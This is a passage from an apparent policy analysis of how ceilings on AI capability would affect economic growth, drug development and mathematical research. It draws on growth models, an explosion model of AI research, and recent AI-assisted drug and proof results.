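The two scenarios differ in how quickly machines improve. In one, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have.

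| | Machines improve as in business overall | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

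Infinite income is impossible, so the last entry only means that growth becomes too fast for the model to describe. The simulation starts in 2020, but the American economy has not been growing at 4.2% per person since then, so the column is better read as showing what would happen some decades after machines everywhere began to improve that quickly.

Each scenario has three endings. Machines may eventually do every task, in which case growth explodes. They may never manage about 3% of tasks, in which case growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. Or the human share of tasks may shrink towards zero without reaching it. In the slower scenario, these three paths are almost identical for the next 75 years, because machines are still taking over tasks that they can do in all three.

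One number, Φ, indicates whether growth will eventually explode. It measures how strongly higher output feeds back into still higher output through research and automation, and it approximately equals

Φ = (people's rate of improvement + automation rate ÷ (1−σ)) ÷ output growth

If Φ is above one, each round of the feedback is larger than the last. In the slower scenario Φ is (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, or just under one, and in the faster scenario it is about two. An automation rate of 1.8% instead of 1.7% would raise Φ above one in the slower scenario, but growth would still accelerate so slowly that little would change this century. The speed of automation in the next few decades therefore matters more to anyone deciding on a ceiling than whether growth eventually explodes.

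Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Jones suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may be the latest invention to do so. But he expects AI to change the world more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### McCluskey's objection

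Peter McCluskey, whose model of a pause appeared above, thinks even the faster scenario is too slow. On Bayesian Investor, he cites a later draft in which growth in that scenario reaches 13% by 2040, but he expects at least 30% by then. He accepts most of Jones and Tonetti's model but disputes the speed of automation. They extrapolate from data that end between 2017 and 2023, which suggest a long tail of tasks that machines are slow to take over. McCluskey argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another, and that the effects are too recent to show in those data.

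Much of the disagreement is about robots. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of those tasks growth requires. He believes that robot software already learns well enough and mainly needs more data and computing power, and that the hardware problems are ordinary engineering. Once human tasks no longer limit output, he says, the elasticity of substitution between human and automated tasks stops mattering. Energy and other physical inputs would then limit growth.

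He is right that data from before current AI cannot rule out a break with the past. But his evidence for a break is mostly about cognitive work, such as the rapid increase in the length of software tasks AI can complete, and he assumes that physical work will follow the same trend. Jones points to self-driving cars as a warning, since they are still spreading slowly more than 20 years after driverless vehicles completed a desert race run by the US military's research agency in 2005.

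McCluskey also grants that people might continue to care for dementia patients, but he considers this care unnecessary for industrial expansion. A country could build factories very quickly without automating care. But Baumol's problem could then return in a much richer economy, with GDP growing much more slowly than the number of factories because people would spend a growing share of their income on care that machines could not provide.

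### When more intelligence stops helping

Physical inputs could limit growth even if AI did all the thinking. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, and Ioana Marinescu, a labour economist, wanted to explain why computer scientists and economists disagree so much about AI. Computer scientists see a technology that is improving very quickly. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording says the price of using a language model is halving about every six months. Economists, however, point to two centuries of steady growth despite many revolutionary technologies.

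*(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) presents a model in which both can be right about their own part of the economy. The model separates intelligence, which AI can multiply as fast as computing improves, from physical production, where buildings, machines and human bodies increase at their usual pace. Output rises quickly at first and then levels off because there is too little physical capacity to carry out every good idea. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation.

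A simplified version shows how quickly it can set in. Suppose that physical production P and intelligence I are equally important, and that the elasticity between them is 0.5. Output is then

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/P + 0.5/I)

If P stays at 1, output changes with intelligence as follows.

| Intelligence | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 |

The first tenfold increase in intelligence raises output by 82%, and any further increase, however large, adds at most another 10%. These figures come from invented weights, but any elasticity below one produces the same pattern. On this account, capping AI at human-level intelligence would lose little output, provided there was plenty of it.

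Workers would also have to change jobs. Stull (2025), summarising the results for the University of Pennsylvania, writes that AI takes over intelligence tasks first, which pushes people towards physical work. Wages may rise at first because AI makes everyone more productive, then fall as automation spreads.

However, AI could increase physical production by designing better robots and factories and then running them. Jones includes this in his optimistic scenario, where AI automates cognitive work, invents better chips and robots, and then combines with the robots to automate physical work. In the formula above, P would then rise along with I. The limit on output would double every 35 years if physical capacity grew by 2% a year, but every five years if robots built more robots quickly enough to raise that growth to about 15% a year.

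On this reply, saturation slows growth but does not permanently cap it. Robots still need metal, electricity and space, and new mines and power stations take years to build. Conversable Economist notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources. Better designs can reduce how much of these a product needs, but not to zero.

This kind of growth may also need only fairly ordinary intelligence. A robot electrician only has to be about as capable as a human electrician. Superhuman AI might design a cheap and reliable robot years before human engineers would, and that head start could be worth a great deal, but human-level systems could then build and operate the robots. Aguirre's rules could block the robots at that stage, because a robot that can take on many trades without supervision combines autonomy, generality and expert skill. A robot that only installs wiring would comply more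 easily.

### Letting investment respond

Jones and Tonetti fix investment at a fifth of output, however profitable AI becomes. In *GATE* (2025), a simulation by the research institute Epoch AI, investors decide how much to spend, although spending very quickly costs extra. The first part of the simulation translates spending on computing power into more capable AI, the second translates capability into automated tasks, and the third calculates the effect on the economy.

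This creates a second feedback loop. Automation raises output, higher output and returns attract more investment in computing, and the additional computing automates more tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite GATE among the studies in which automating both goods production and research can lead to explosive growth. In GATE, a large enough investment in chips can make automation speed up faster than past experience with machines suggests, while Jones and Tonetti's own model keeps to the pace of that experience.

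Neither approach has a long enough track record to favour it over the other. The historical model might miss a real change in what machines can do. GATE depends on an assumed relationship between computing power and the share of tasks AI can perform, and nobody has observed that relationship near full automation. Users can change the assumptions in an online version, so GATE is most useful for finding out what a given belief about AI implies.

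The two approaches also differ on how much a limit on computing power, such as Aguirre's cap or the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill, would reduce growth. In a model like GATE, a binding limit on training would immediately break the feedback loop between investment and automation. If automation instead continues at its historical pace regardless of how much companies spend on training, the same limit would have little effect on growth for decades.

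### What weak links imply for a ceiling

Weak links reduce the value of making AI superhuman at work it can already do. Improving AI from very good to perfect at coding adds little to output if testing, approval or construction holds up the finished product. The largest gains should therefore come when automation is nearly complete and the last weak links disappear. In the essay based on the same research as his talk, Jones likewise writes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

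A ceiling that left a few essential tasks to people could therefore greatly reduce output in the long run. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, suppose that AI could do 99% of tasks but the law reserved 10% for people. If freed workers could move to other tasks, output would be 100 instead of 10,000, a loss of 99%. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, the loss would be 96% if workers moved and 63% if they didn't. These figures exaggerate what any real economy would lose, because they assume unlimited AI on the permitted tasks. They also assume that the reserved tasks are indispensable. Requiring a person to approve every stage of production could reduce output a lot, but reserving chess tournaments for people would have almost no effect.

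How soon unautomated tasks limit growth depends on how fast machines improve. At the pace of the past 70 years, leaving 3% of tasks to people would make almost no difference to income for 75 years. But if machines improve everywhere as fast as they have in computing, leaving that 3% to people could mean ordinary prosperity in 2060 instead of an explosion in output.

These large gains do not necessarily require superintelligence. People in 1950 could already do every task on Jones and Tonetti's lists. AI that matched people at all of these tasks, with robots for the physical ones, would remove the last human weak link without being better than the best humans at anything. Like RAND's results, the models therefore suggest that limiting AI's autonomy would reduce the gains much more than keeping its abilities below the superhuman level. However, the models leave out products and discoveries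 that no human could have made.

Weak links may also bring the dangers of AI before most of its benefits. A car needs all its essential parts to run, so breaking one is enough to stop it. Similarly, Jones argues that AI that was superhuman only at software engineering would do little for growth while other tasks held the economy back, but a criminal could still use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

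## What more intelligence can speed up in medicine and science

Medical research has weak links of its own, because cells take days to grow and patients take months or years to get better or worse. Dario Amodei's forecast that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biology into five to ten depends on how far intelligence can get past such delays. He suggests treating intelligence as economists treat labour or capital, and asking about its "marginal returns", or how much being smarter helps with a particular task and how soon. A laboratory that is waiting for its mice to age gains little from a cleverer biologist, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots.

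### What limits intelligence

Amodei lists five limits on what greater intelligence can speed up. One is that processes in the outside world take time, and many experiments have to happen in sequence because each builds on the last. Another is that data may be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, unless they got a bigger accelerator built sooner.

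Some systems are too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, a forecaster whose measurements are a million times more precise can predict only about 20 days further ahead, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Nothing can break the laws of physics, either. Human laws, habits and governments also slow progress, and Amodei thinks a well-behaved AI would respect them even where they are inefficient.

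He expects every limit except physical law to loosen with time. AI might learn from cells in a dish what researchers now need live animals to learn, build instruments that collect the missing data, or help improve the system of clinical trials. Progress would therefore be slow at first and faster later.

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives progress in biology, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things. He thinks more intelligence would speed up these discoveries, because the same few people often make them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue many at once.

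This evidence is only suggestive. Famous scientists also attract more money and better students, and a list of successes leaves out the equally ingenious projects that failed. Turning a discovery into a treatment can also take many years. Regulators approved the first CRISPR therapy in late 2023, eleven years after researchers showed that the tool could cut DNA at a chosen place.

Amodei allows for some of this delay. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, because he thinks any line of research needs a minimum time for trial and error, however many others run in parallel.

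### One drug from target to approval

The development of rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, illustrates how time is spent in making a drug. The disease gradually scars the lungs, and existing drugs slow it without reversing it. According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), one of the company's AI programs identified a protein called TNIK as the target, and another designed a molecule to block it.

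The drug then had to go through the same kinds of trials as any other. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports the results of a 12-week trial with 71 patients. Those who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The results are encouraging, but the groups were small and 12 weeks is a short time in a disease that lasts years.

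The first patient in the final trial took the drug in September 2026. The trial will follow each of its 320 participants for 52 weeks, at 47 centres in China. Its lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of this phase "under favorable conditions" (quoted in Insilico Medicine, 2026). Patients outside trials are therefore unlikely to get the drug before 2029.

Most drugs that enter human trials are never approved. Industry studies disagree about the averages, so the table below uses round numbers roughly in line with theirs. In the table, 8% of drugs that enter human trials win approval, about the rate the American trade group BIO found for 2011 to 2020.

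| Stage | Years | Share that pass | Cost per candidate | What better prediction could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | 4 | 50% | $15 million | Most of it |
| Safety tests in cells and animals | 1 | 70% | $5 million | Part of it, if regulators accept simulations |
| Phase I: safety in a small group | 1.5 | 50% | $25 million | Little |
| Phase II: first signs that the drug works | 2.5 | 30% | $60 million | Recruitment, if the effect is large |
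| Phase III: proof in a large group | 3 | 60% | $250 million | Recruitment, but not the time patients take to respond |
| Regulator's review | 1 | 90% | Small by comparison | Some of the analysis |

If AI made discovery, the first stage, instantaneous, the total wait would fall from 13 years to nine. Unlimited computing power would therefore leave more than two thirds of the wait in place if it sped up only discovery, though Joel Thayer suggested in Townhall that computation may now be the bottleneck in biomedicine.

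Suppose instead that discovery stayed slow, but AI chose targets so well that 60% of drugs passed Phase II. Each drug would still take 13 years, but 16% of those entering trials would succeed instead of 8%. Spending on trials per approved drug would fall by less than half, from about $1.1 billion to $0.8 billion, because twice as many drugs would go on to Phase III, the most expensive phase.

Doubling the success rate of drugs in trials is worth more in the long run than making discovery instant. If 100 drugs enter trials every year, about eight are approved. Instant discovery would bring four years' worth of drugs forward, a one-off gain of about 32 approvals. Doubling the success rate would add eight approvals every year, matching that gain after four years and exceeding it from then on. Companies with an endless supply of candidates could also start more trials, but they would soon run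 short of money and willing patients.

Amodei's forecast needs the trials themselves to become much shorter. At nine years per drug, a cure that AI designed on its first day would arrive near the end of his window of five to ten years, and nobody would have time to learn from failures. He assumes about one year from start to finish. His reasoning is that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so it takes a huge study to distinguish their benefits from chance. The statistics support him. A standard rule of thumb is

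patients needed per group = 16 ÷ d²

where d is the drug's effect, measured in standard deviations of whatever the doctors are tracking. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients per group. A drug four times as strong needs 25.

But a more effective drug does not always allow a shorter trial. Rentosertib's final trial measures how much lung function patients lose in a year, so it has to last a year. Researchers also need many patients to detect rare side effects, however well the drug works. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 1,000, they must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

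Amodei points out that regulators cleared the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and thinks two months would have been enough. But the virus was spreading so quickly that the trials soon recorded enough infections to compare the vaccine and placebo groups. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease would have to wait far longer for people to fall ill. Amodei recognises a similar problem with ageing, which takes decades.

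### What AI-designed drugs have achieved

Zasocitinib, another AI-designed pill, is closer to approval than rentosertib. It treats psoriasis, a disease that causes scaly patches on the skin. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that after 16 weeks in two Phase III trials, 61% and 52% of patients taking zasocitinib had improved by at least 90%, compared with 4–5% on a placebo and 16–17% on an existing pill, Otezla.

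Takeda, which owns zasocitinib, has since tested it against Sotyktu, a rival pill. Zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients, over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. Takeda expects a decision from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the first quarter of 2027.

These are company results, but they come from large controlled trials and are good evidence that AI can help design an effective drug. They are weaker evidence that AI can make new discoveries, because Sotyktu already blocked the same protein. Icotyde, a competing pill the FDA has already approved, cleared skin about as often in its own trials, although differences between trials make such comparisons unreliable.

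Neither zasocitinib nor rentosertib needed AI anywhere near the disputed ceilings. The FDA gave rentosertib a special status for rare-disease drugs in February 2023, the month before OpenAI released GPT-4, so the software that designed it predates today's agents. People ran the trials for both drugs. All three proposed ceilings would allow such tools.

AI tools help some research more than others, though. *Bridging Distant Ideas*, by Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), reviews research showing that AI speeds up drug discovery most for drugs of medium novelty, and in firms with enough expertise to weed out false leads. AI also tends to draw scientists towards subjects with plentiful data. In one study it cites, scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, though more productive scientists may simply adopt AI sooner. The range of topics in that study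 shrank by nearly 5%. AlphaFold, however, drew basic research towards proteins whose shapes were previously unknown.

More capable AI might not lead companies to make bolder discoveries. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, automating some research tasks encourages firms to combine distant ideas, but beyond a certain point, rivals can replace each invention so quickly that firms prefer smaller, safer improvements. The model has not yet been tested against data, but it gives a reason why breakthroughs might not increase as fast as the supply of intelligence.

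### Mathematics needs no laboratory

AI has advanced much faster in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes six months of results, starting in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the unit distance conjecture. The conjecture is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart.

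In September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The problem asks whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published related results the same day and announced a stronger one in November. They also disputed credit with OpenAI. Buckmaster alleged that an OpenAI researcher had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge works at Anthropic. The researcher denies this.

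OpenAI then released hundreds of results at once in October. Understanding AI counts 706, while *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a count of 377 from Quanta Magazine, which reported that most came from a single prompt. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that OpenAI supplied computer-checkable proofs for many of the results and warned that others could contain errors.

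The most strongly verified result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are spread along the number line. Alpöge, who found the proof with Claude, released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Common Dreams' description of the proof as unverified is therefore out of date.

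The volunteers behind that statement confirmed that experts had written the hypothesis correctly in Lean, that Alpöge's code compiled, that it proved exactly this hypothesis, and that several independent programs accepted the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that independent programs help because a bug in one version of the checker is unlikely to appear in another written in a different language. The certificate covers the original hypothesis, but Alpöge also claims to have proved a broader version, on which many other results in number theory depend.

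No human yet fully understands the Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard notes in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to pay. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. The hypothesis has no immediate practical applications (IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*), so the proof's value for now is mostly scientific.

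Volunteers needed one day to check a solution to the most famous problem in mathematics, while doctors need years to test a pill for one lung disease. A computer can check a proof without outside evidence, because each step either follows from the previous ones or doesn't. But researchers can only find out whether a drug is safe by observing what happens in people's bodies. Understanding is slow in both fields, however. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to distil the ideas in Alpöge's code.

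None of these results required superintelligence, since all of them lie in a single field. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting and found a substitute for the step that fails for whole numbers. Claude worked out crucial details and near the end "far outpaced" him, so it was better than an expert at part of his own work. But Understanding AI raises the possibility that this ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. If so, a ban on AI that is superhuman in most fields would still allow AI with this ability.

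Stricter rules could have blocked this mathematical work. Alpöge directed Claude for months, so a regulator might class Claude as an expert system under human control. A model that solves open problems from a single prompt looks more like an independent researcher, which Aguirre's limit on autonomy would forbid. The temporary pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would probably have stopped both companies, because it covers large unreleased models and both companies used internal models.

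How long a ban would have delayed the proof depends on how soon people would have found it otherwise. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, in which case the delay would have been more than two decades. But on the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician released a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. Readers using AI reported problems in it within hours. If Masullo can repair them, a ban would have delayed the proof very little.

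### Replacing experiments with simulation

If a computer could check a drug as it checks a proof, most of the nine years after discovery would disappear. Amodei hopes that better cell and animal models, or simulations, will partly achieve this by reducing the number of attempts drug developers need in human trials.

Some commenters on the forum LessWrong think Amodei's essay is too cautious because he imagines AI staying only slightly smarter than the best humans, when it might become far smarter. One doubts that anyone can be confident his bottlenecks are unavoidable, since AI could put many times more thought into each than civilisation has put into any topic. Another expects that humanlike robots could speed up physical experiments at least tenfold, even if more exotic technology proves impossible.

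AlphaFold is the best evidence that AI can replace experiments, because its predictions already replace many of them. But AlphaFold learned from solved protein structures, and nobody has a comparable record of how new drugs affect whole patients. The data are scarcest for the most original drugs. Before rentosertib, nobody had linked its target to fibrosis, so no earlier trial could have shown what blocking it would do to patients' lungs. Rentosertib's developer, Insilico, uses AI to predict the results of its trials but still has to run them.

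Chaos is a weaker objection, because a simulation would only have to predict the drug's average effect and its dangers, not every molecule in a patient's body. A climate forecast similarly does not have to predict the weather on a particular afternoon.

An imperfect simulation can also be useful. Today, 8% of drugs succeed in trials. If a simulation approved four in five of these and rejected 64% of the others, 16% of the drugs it approved would succeed, double the current rate. A simulation would have to be much more accurate to replace trials. For 95% of the drugs it approved to be ones that would succeed, it would have to reject 99.6% of those that would fail while still approving four in five of those that would succeed.

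Every proposed ceiling would allow a specialised tool that met the easier standard, and such a tool would bring the larger of the two gains in the earlier example. Nobody knows what it would take to meet the harder standard. If it takes an understanding of the body that no team of human-level minds could reach, a ceiling would delay every new drug by years. But it may instead take measurements from many thousands of patients over many years, which a superintelligence would also have to wait for.

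## Many copies of human-level AI compared with AI of higher quality

A limit on superhuman AI would sacrifice little value if enough human-level systems could together do what one superhuman system could do alone. Most growth models, including RAND's, assume they could. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the number of minds from their quality, which helps show where that assumption might fail.

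### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reprints Bostrom's example of a mind running a million times as fast as ours, which could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. To a mind running 10,000 times as fast, a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to fall.

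A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation in many general fields. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on the book *Superintelligence*, this kind of system is best at work that can be split into parts, and adding minds or organising them better improves it.

In *Quality superintelligence*, Pablo and Leo follow Bostrom in defining a quality superintelligence as a system that thinks at least as fast as a typical person and far more intelligently. It can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice. Bostrom compares this gap to the one between people and other animals. A million chimpanzees, for example, could not prove a theorem that one mathematics student can.

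A million human-level agents working at human speed would be fewer than the world's researchers, so they would hardly count as a collective superintelligence. At a hundred times human speed, as in Amodei's "country of geniuses", they probably would count if they were well organised. But a legal limit on quality alone would apply to each copy separately, so the whole population would be lawful. The draft British bill could still forbid it, because its test is whether an AI system could overpower the state, and a large enough population of human-level agents might.

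Bostrom also expects that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the other two. Millions of agents that comply with a ceiling on AI quality might therefore be able to design an AI that exceeds it. Such a ceiling would also require a limit on automated AI research, even if nobody objected to the agents themselves.

### What a hundred times as many copies would achieve

Growth models usually assume that research progress depends on the number of researchers N as follows:

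rate of progress = constant × N^λ

If λ is 1, each extra researcher adds as much as the one before, but if λ is below 1, each adds less because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts. The table shows how many times faster progress becomes when only the number of copies changes.

| Increase in copies | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 10 | 32 | 100 |
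| 10,000 times | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 | 32,000 | 1,000,000 |

Nobody knows λ for AI researchers. Copies of one model might duplicate more work than people do, because the same training inclines them towards the same ideas. But they might duplicate less, because they could share memories and divide up the approaches before they start.

The history of science is little help in estimating λ. One reader of *Superintelligence 5* claims that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, about as much as the number of scientists grew. Taken literally, this would mean that the extra scientists added no significant advances and that λ was close to zero, but the reader did not post the data.

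Other readers blamed the lack of easy discoveries. One, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said the first experiments were simple enough for many laboratories, while the later ones were "insanely hard". This reader also doubted that science would keep its current pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s.

Researchers working at the same time can duplicate each other's work, which affects large numbers of AI copies the most. The growing difficulty of discoveries affects any later researcher, whether one fast mind or a million slow ones. The historical record mixes the two effects, so it cannot be used to tell how large either is.

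### Why speed can be worth more than numbers

A single fast mind knows what it has already tried and can use each result to choose the next step. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person who works ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one person working at normal speed.

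If every researcher thinks *s* times as fast, a calendar year contains *s* years of research, including all the conversations between colleagues. Before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find, this gives

rate of progress = constant × s × N^λ

If λ is 0.5, ten thousand copies at human speed make 100 times as much progress as one. One hundred copies at a hundred times human speed do the same amount of thinking but make 1,000 times as much progress as one copy at human speed. If a law limited each copy to human speed, a company would need a million copies to keep up with those hundred fast ones, and about a hundred times as much hardware. Such a law would therefore hold back research far more than office work, where extra agents can take on extra tasks. In laboratory science, however, fast copies would still have to wait for cells to grow.

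*Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well. A group might bring more varied knowledge, but a fast mind could try one approach after another.

Current AI agents do not use extra time very well. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a machine-learning problem. Doubling their working time from six hours to twelve raised the average score only from 52.0 to 52.7 out of 100. Two agents that shared notes and worked for six hours each, also twelve hours in total, raised it by 5.4 points. The study covered one task and one fairly small model, but it suggests that an agent can get stuck on an approach that another agent would avoid.

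### Problems that numbers may not solve

The formula with N^λ implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the AI policy research organisation GovAI argues that this is implausible. He points out that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

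Whether many copies of human-level AI could match AI of higher quality depends partly on how soon researchers can tell that they are on the right track. Suppose a problem requires ten insights, and an ordinary researcher has a one in ten chance of getting each one right on a given attempt. If researchers can confirm each insight before looking for the next, they need about 100 attempts. If they can check only the finished answer, they need about ten billion attempts at the whole problem.

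A better researcher with a 50% chance of finding each insight would need only about a thousand attempts to reach the full answer, so each of those attempts is worth ten million by ordinary researchers. If ordinary researchers have no chance of finding one of the insights, they won't reach the full answer however many of them work on it.

Programmers often get useful feedback while they work, because they can test each part of a program separately. Mathematicians get less of this feedback than it might seem, because a proof checker can confirm that a step is valid but not whether it leads towards the theorem.

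### Tadepalli's model of AI research

Tadepalli replaces the single number N with two quantities. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research output AI produces per unit of computing on those tasks. With a fixed stock of chips, raising efficiency is like adding more AI researchers.

The equation for progress resembles RAND's:

rate of increase in A = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

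A is the level of AI technology, R is research output, δ is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each research task complements the others, so AI research has its own weak links. Let H be the number of human researchers, X the AI labour measured in human researchers, *a* the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Research output can then never exceed either of these limits:

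H + X

H ÷ (1 − a)^(1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. If AI can do half of the tasks, research output can reach at most about six times what the human staff would produce alone, however cheap AI becomes, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 99% of the tasks but the chips support only as much AI labour as there are human researchers, output can at most double, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. Both the range of tasks AI can do and the amount of AI labour therefore limit research output.

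He uses the model to ask whether a software intelligence explosion is likely, meaning AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software alone, with computing hardware and human staff held fixed. Each doubling of cumulative research has to more than pay for the next, in both capability and efficiency. He expresses this as two returns, and both must be above one. For efficiency,

return = growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research input = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

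Both growth rates are annual and continuously compounded, so 0.92 means that AI's output per unit of computing multiplies by about 2.5 each year. The efficiency figure combines four estimates, mainly of how fast the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a science test has fallen. The research figure is the growth in staff at leading AI companies.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. He attributes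 46% of the growth in the horizon to better software and the rest to more computing. These estimates give a capability return of 3.45.

| | Baseline return | Middle 95% of runs | Runs with a return above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Each of the 200,000 simulations uses a different combination of plausible inputs. An explosion occurs in 49% of them, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the simulations, so it is usually the tighter limit. It is also the main source of uncertainty. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

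These results point to a weakness in a ceiling defined only by what AI can do. Companies could obey it and still make permitted AI cheaper to run, which would loosen the tighter limit. Tadepalli suggests that a government that wants to prevent an explosion should restrain efficiency first. At his baseline, reducing the efficiency return by about 6% would be enough to prevent one. He does not explain how a regulator would enforce this, and cheaper AI is also much of what customers want.

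The model covers only AI research, so its results don't apply directly to drugs or economic growth. It also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, and a shortage of it could stop an explosion even if AI labour were plentiful. The data are patchy, with staff growth figures mostly from late 2022 onwards and the main efficiency estimate covering April 2024 to November 2025. Because the calculation uses observed growth rates, it doesn't need to estimate λ separately, so it doesn't show how much copies duplicate one another's work.

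The model's most important limitation for comparing copies with quality is that it counts an AI that does a task brilliantly the same as one that does it adequately at a low enough cost. Radford and the students are therefore still interchangeable at any task both can do. AI that chose research directions far better than any person would count only as more efficient. The model also limits AI's capability to tasks that humans can do. Tadepalli's paper is good evidence that large numbers cannot replace missing abilities, but it does not measure what superhuman quality would be worth.

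### Many weak models against one strong one

Experiments with existing models test more directly how well numbers can substitute for quality. Wang and colleagues' main experiment used Qwen3.8-27B, a small model that anyone can download, on 12 long tasks such as speeding up chip software and writing formal proofs. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted.

Independent agents soon stopped improving. The best of 50 achieved between 81% and 100% of the gain that 100 agents brought. This is what statistics would predict. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of N attempts is roughly

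average + standard deviation × √(2 ln N)

If the quality of a model's attempts is normally distributed, the best of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. A single attempt by a model whose mean is five standard deviations higher should therefore be, on average, about as good as the first model's best of a million.

Ten teams of ten agents, whose members shared discoveries on a forum, beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. On one task, formalising a difficult theorem, the best team scored 55 out of 100 and the best independent agent scored 19. But a single team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it, apparently because its members copied one another and settled on one solution. Putting one agent in charge of the others also lowered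 scores, because the workers had to wait for their manager.

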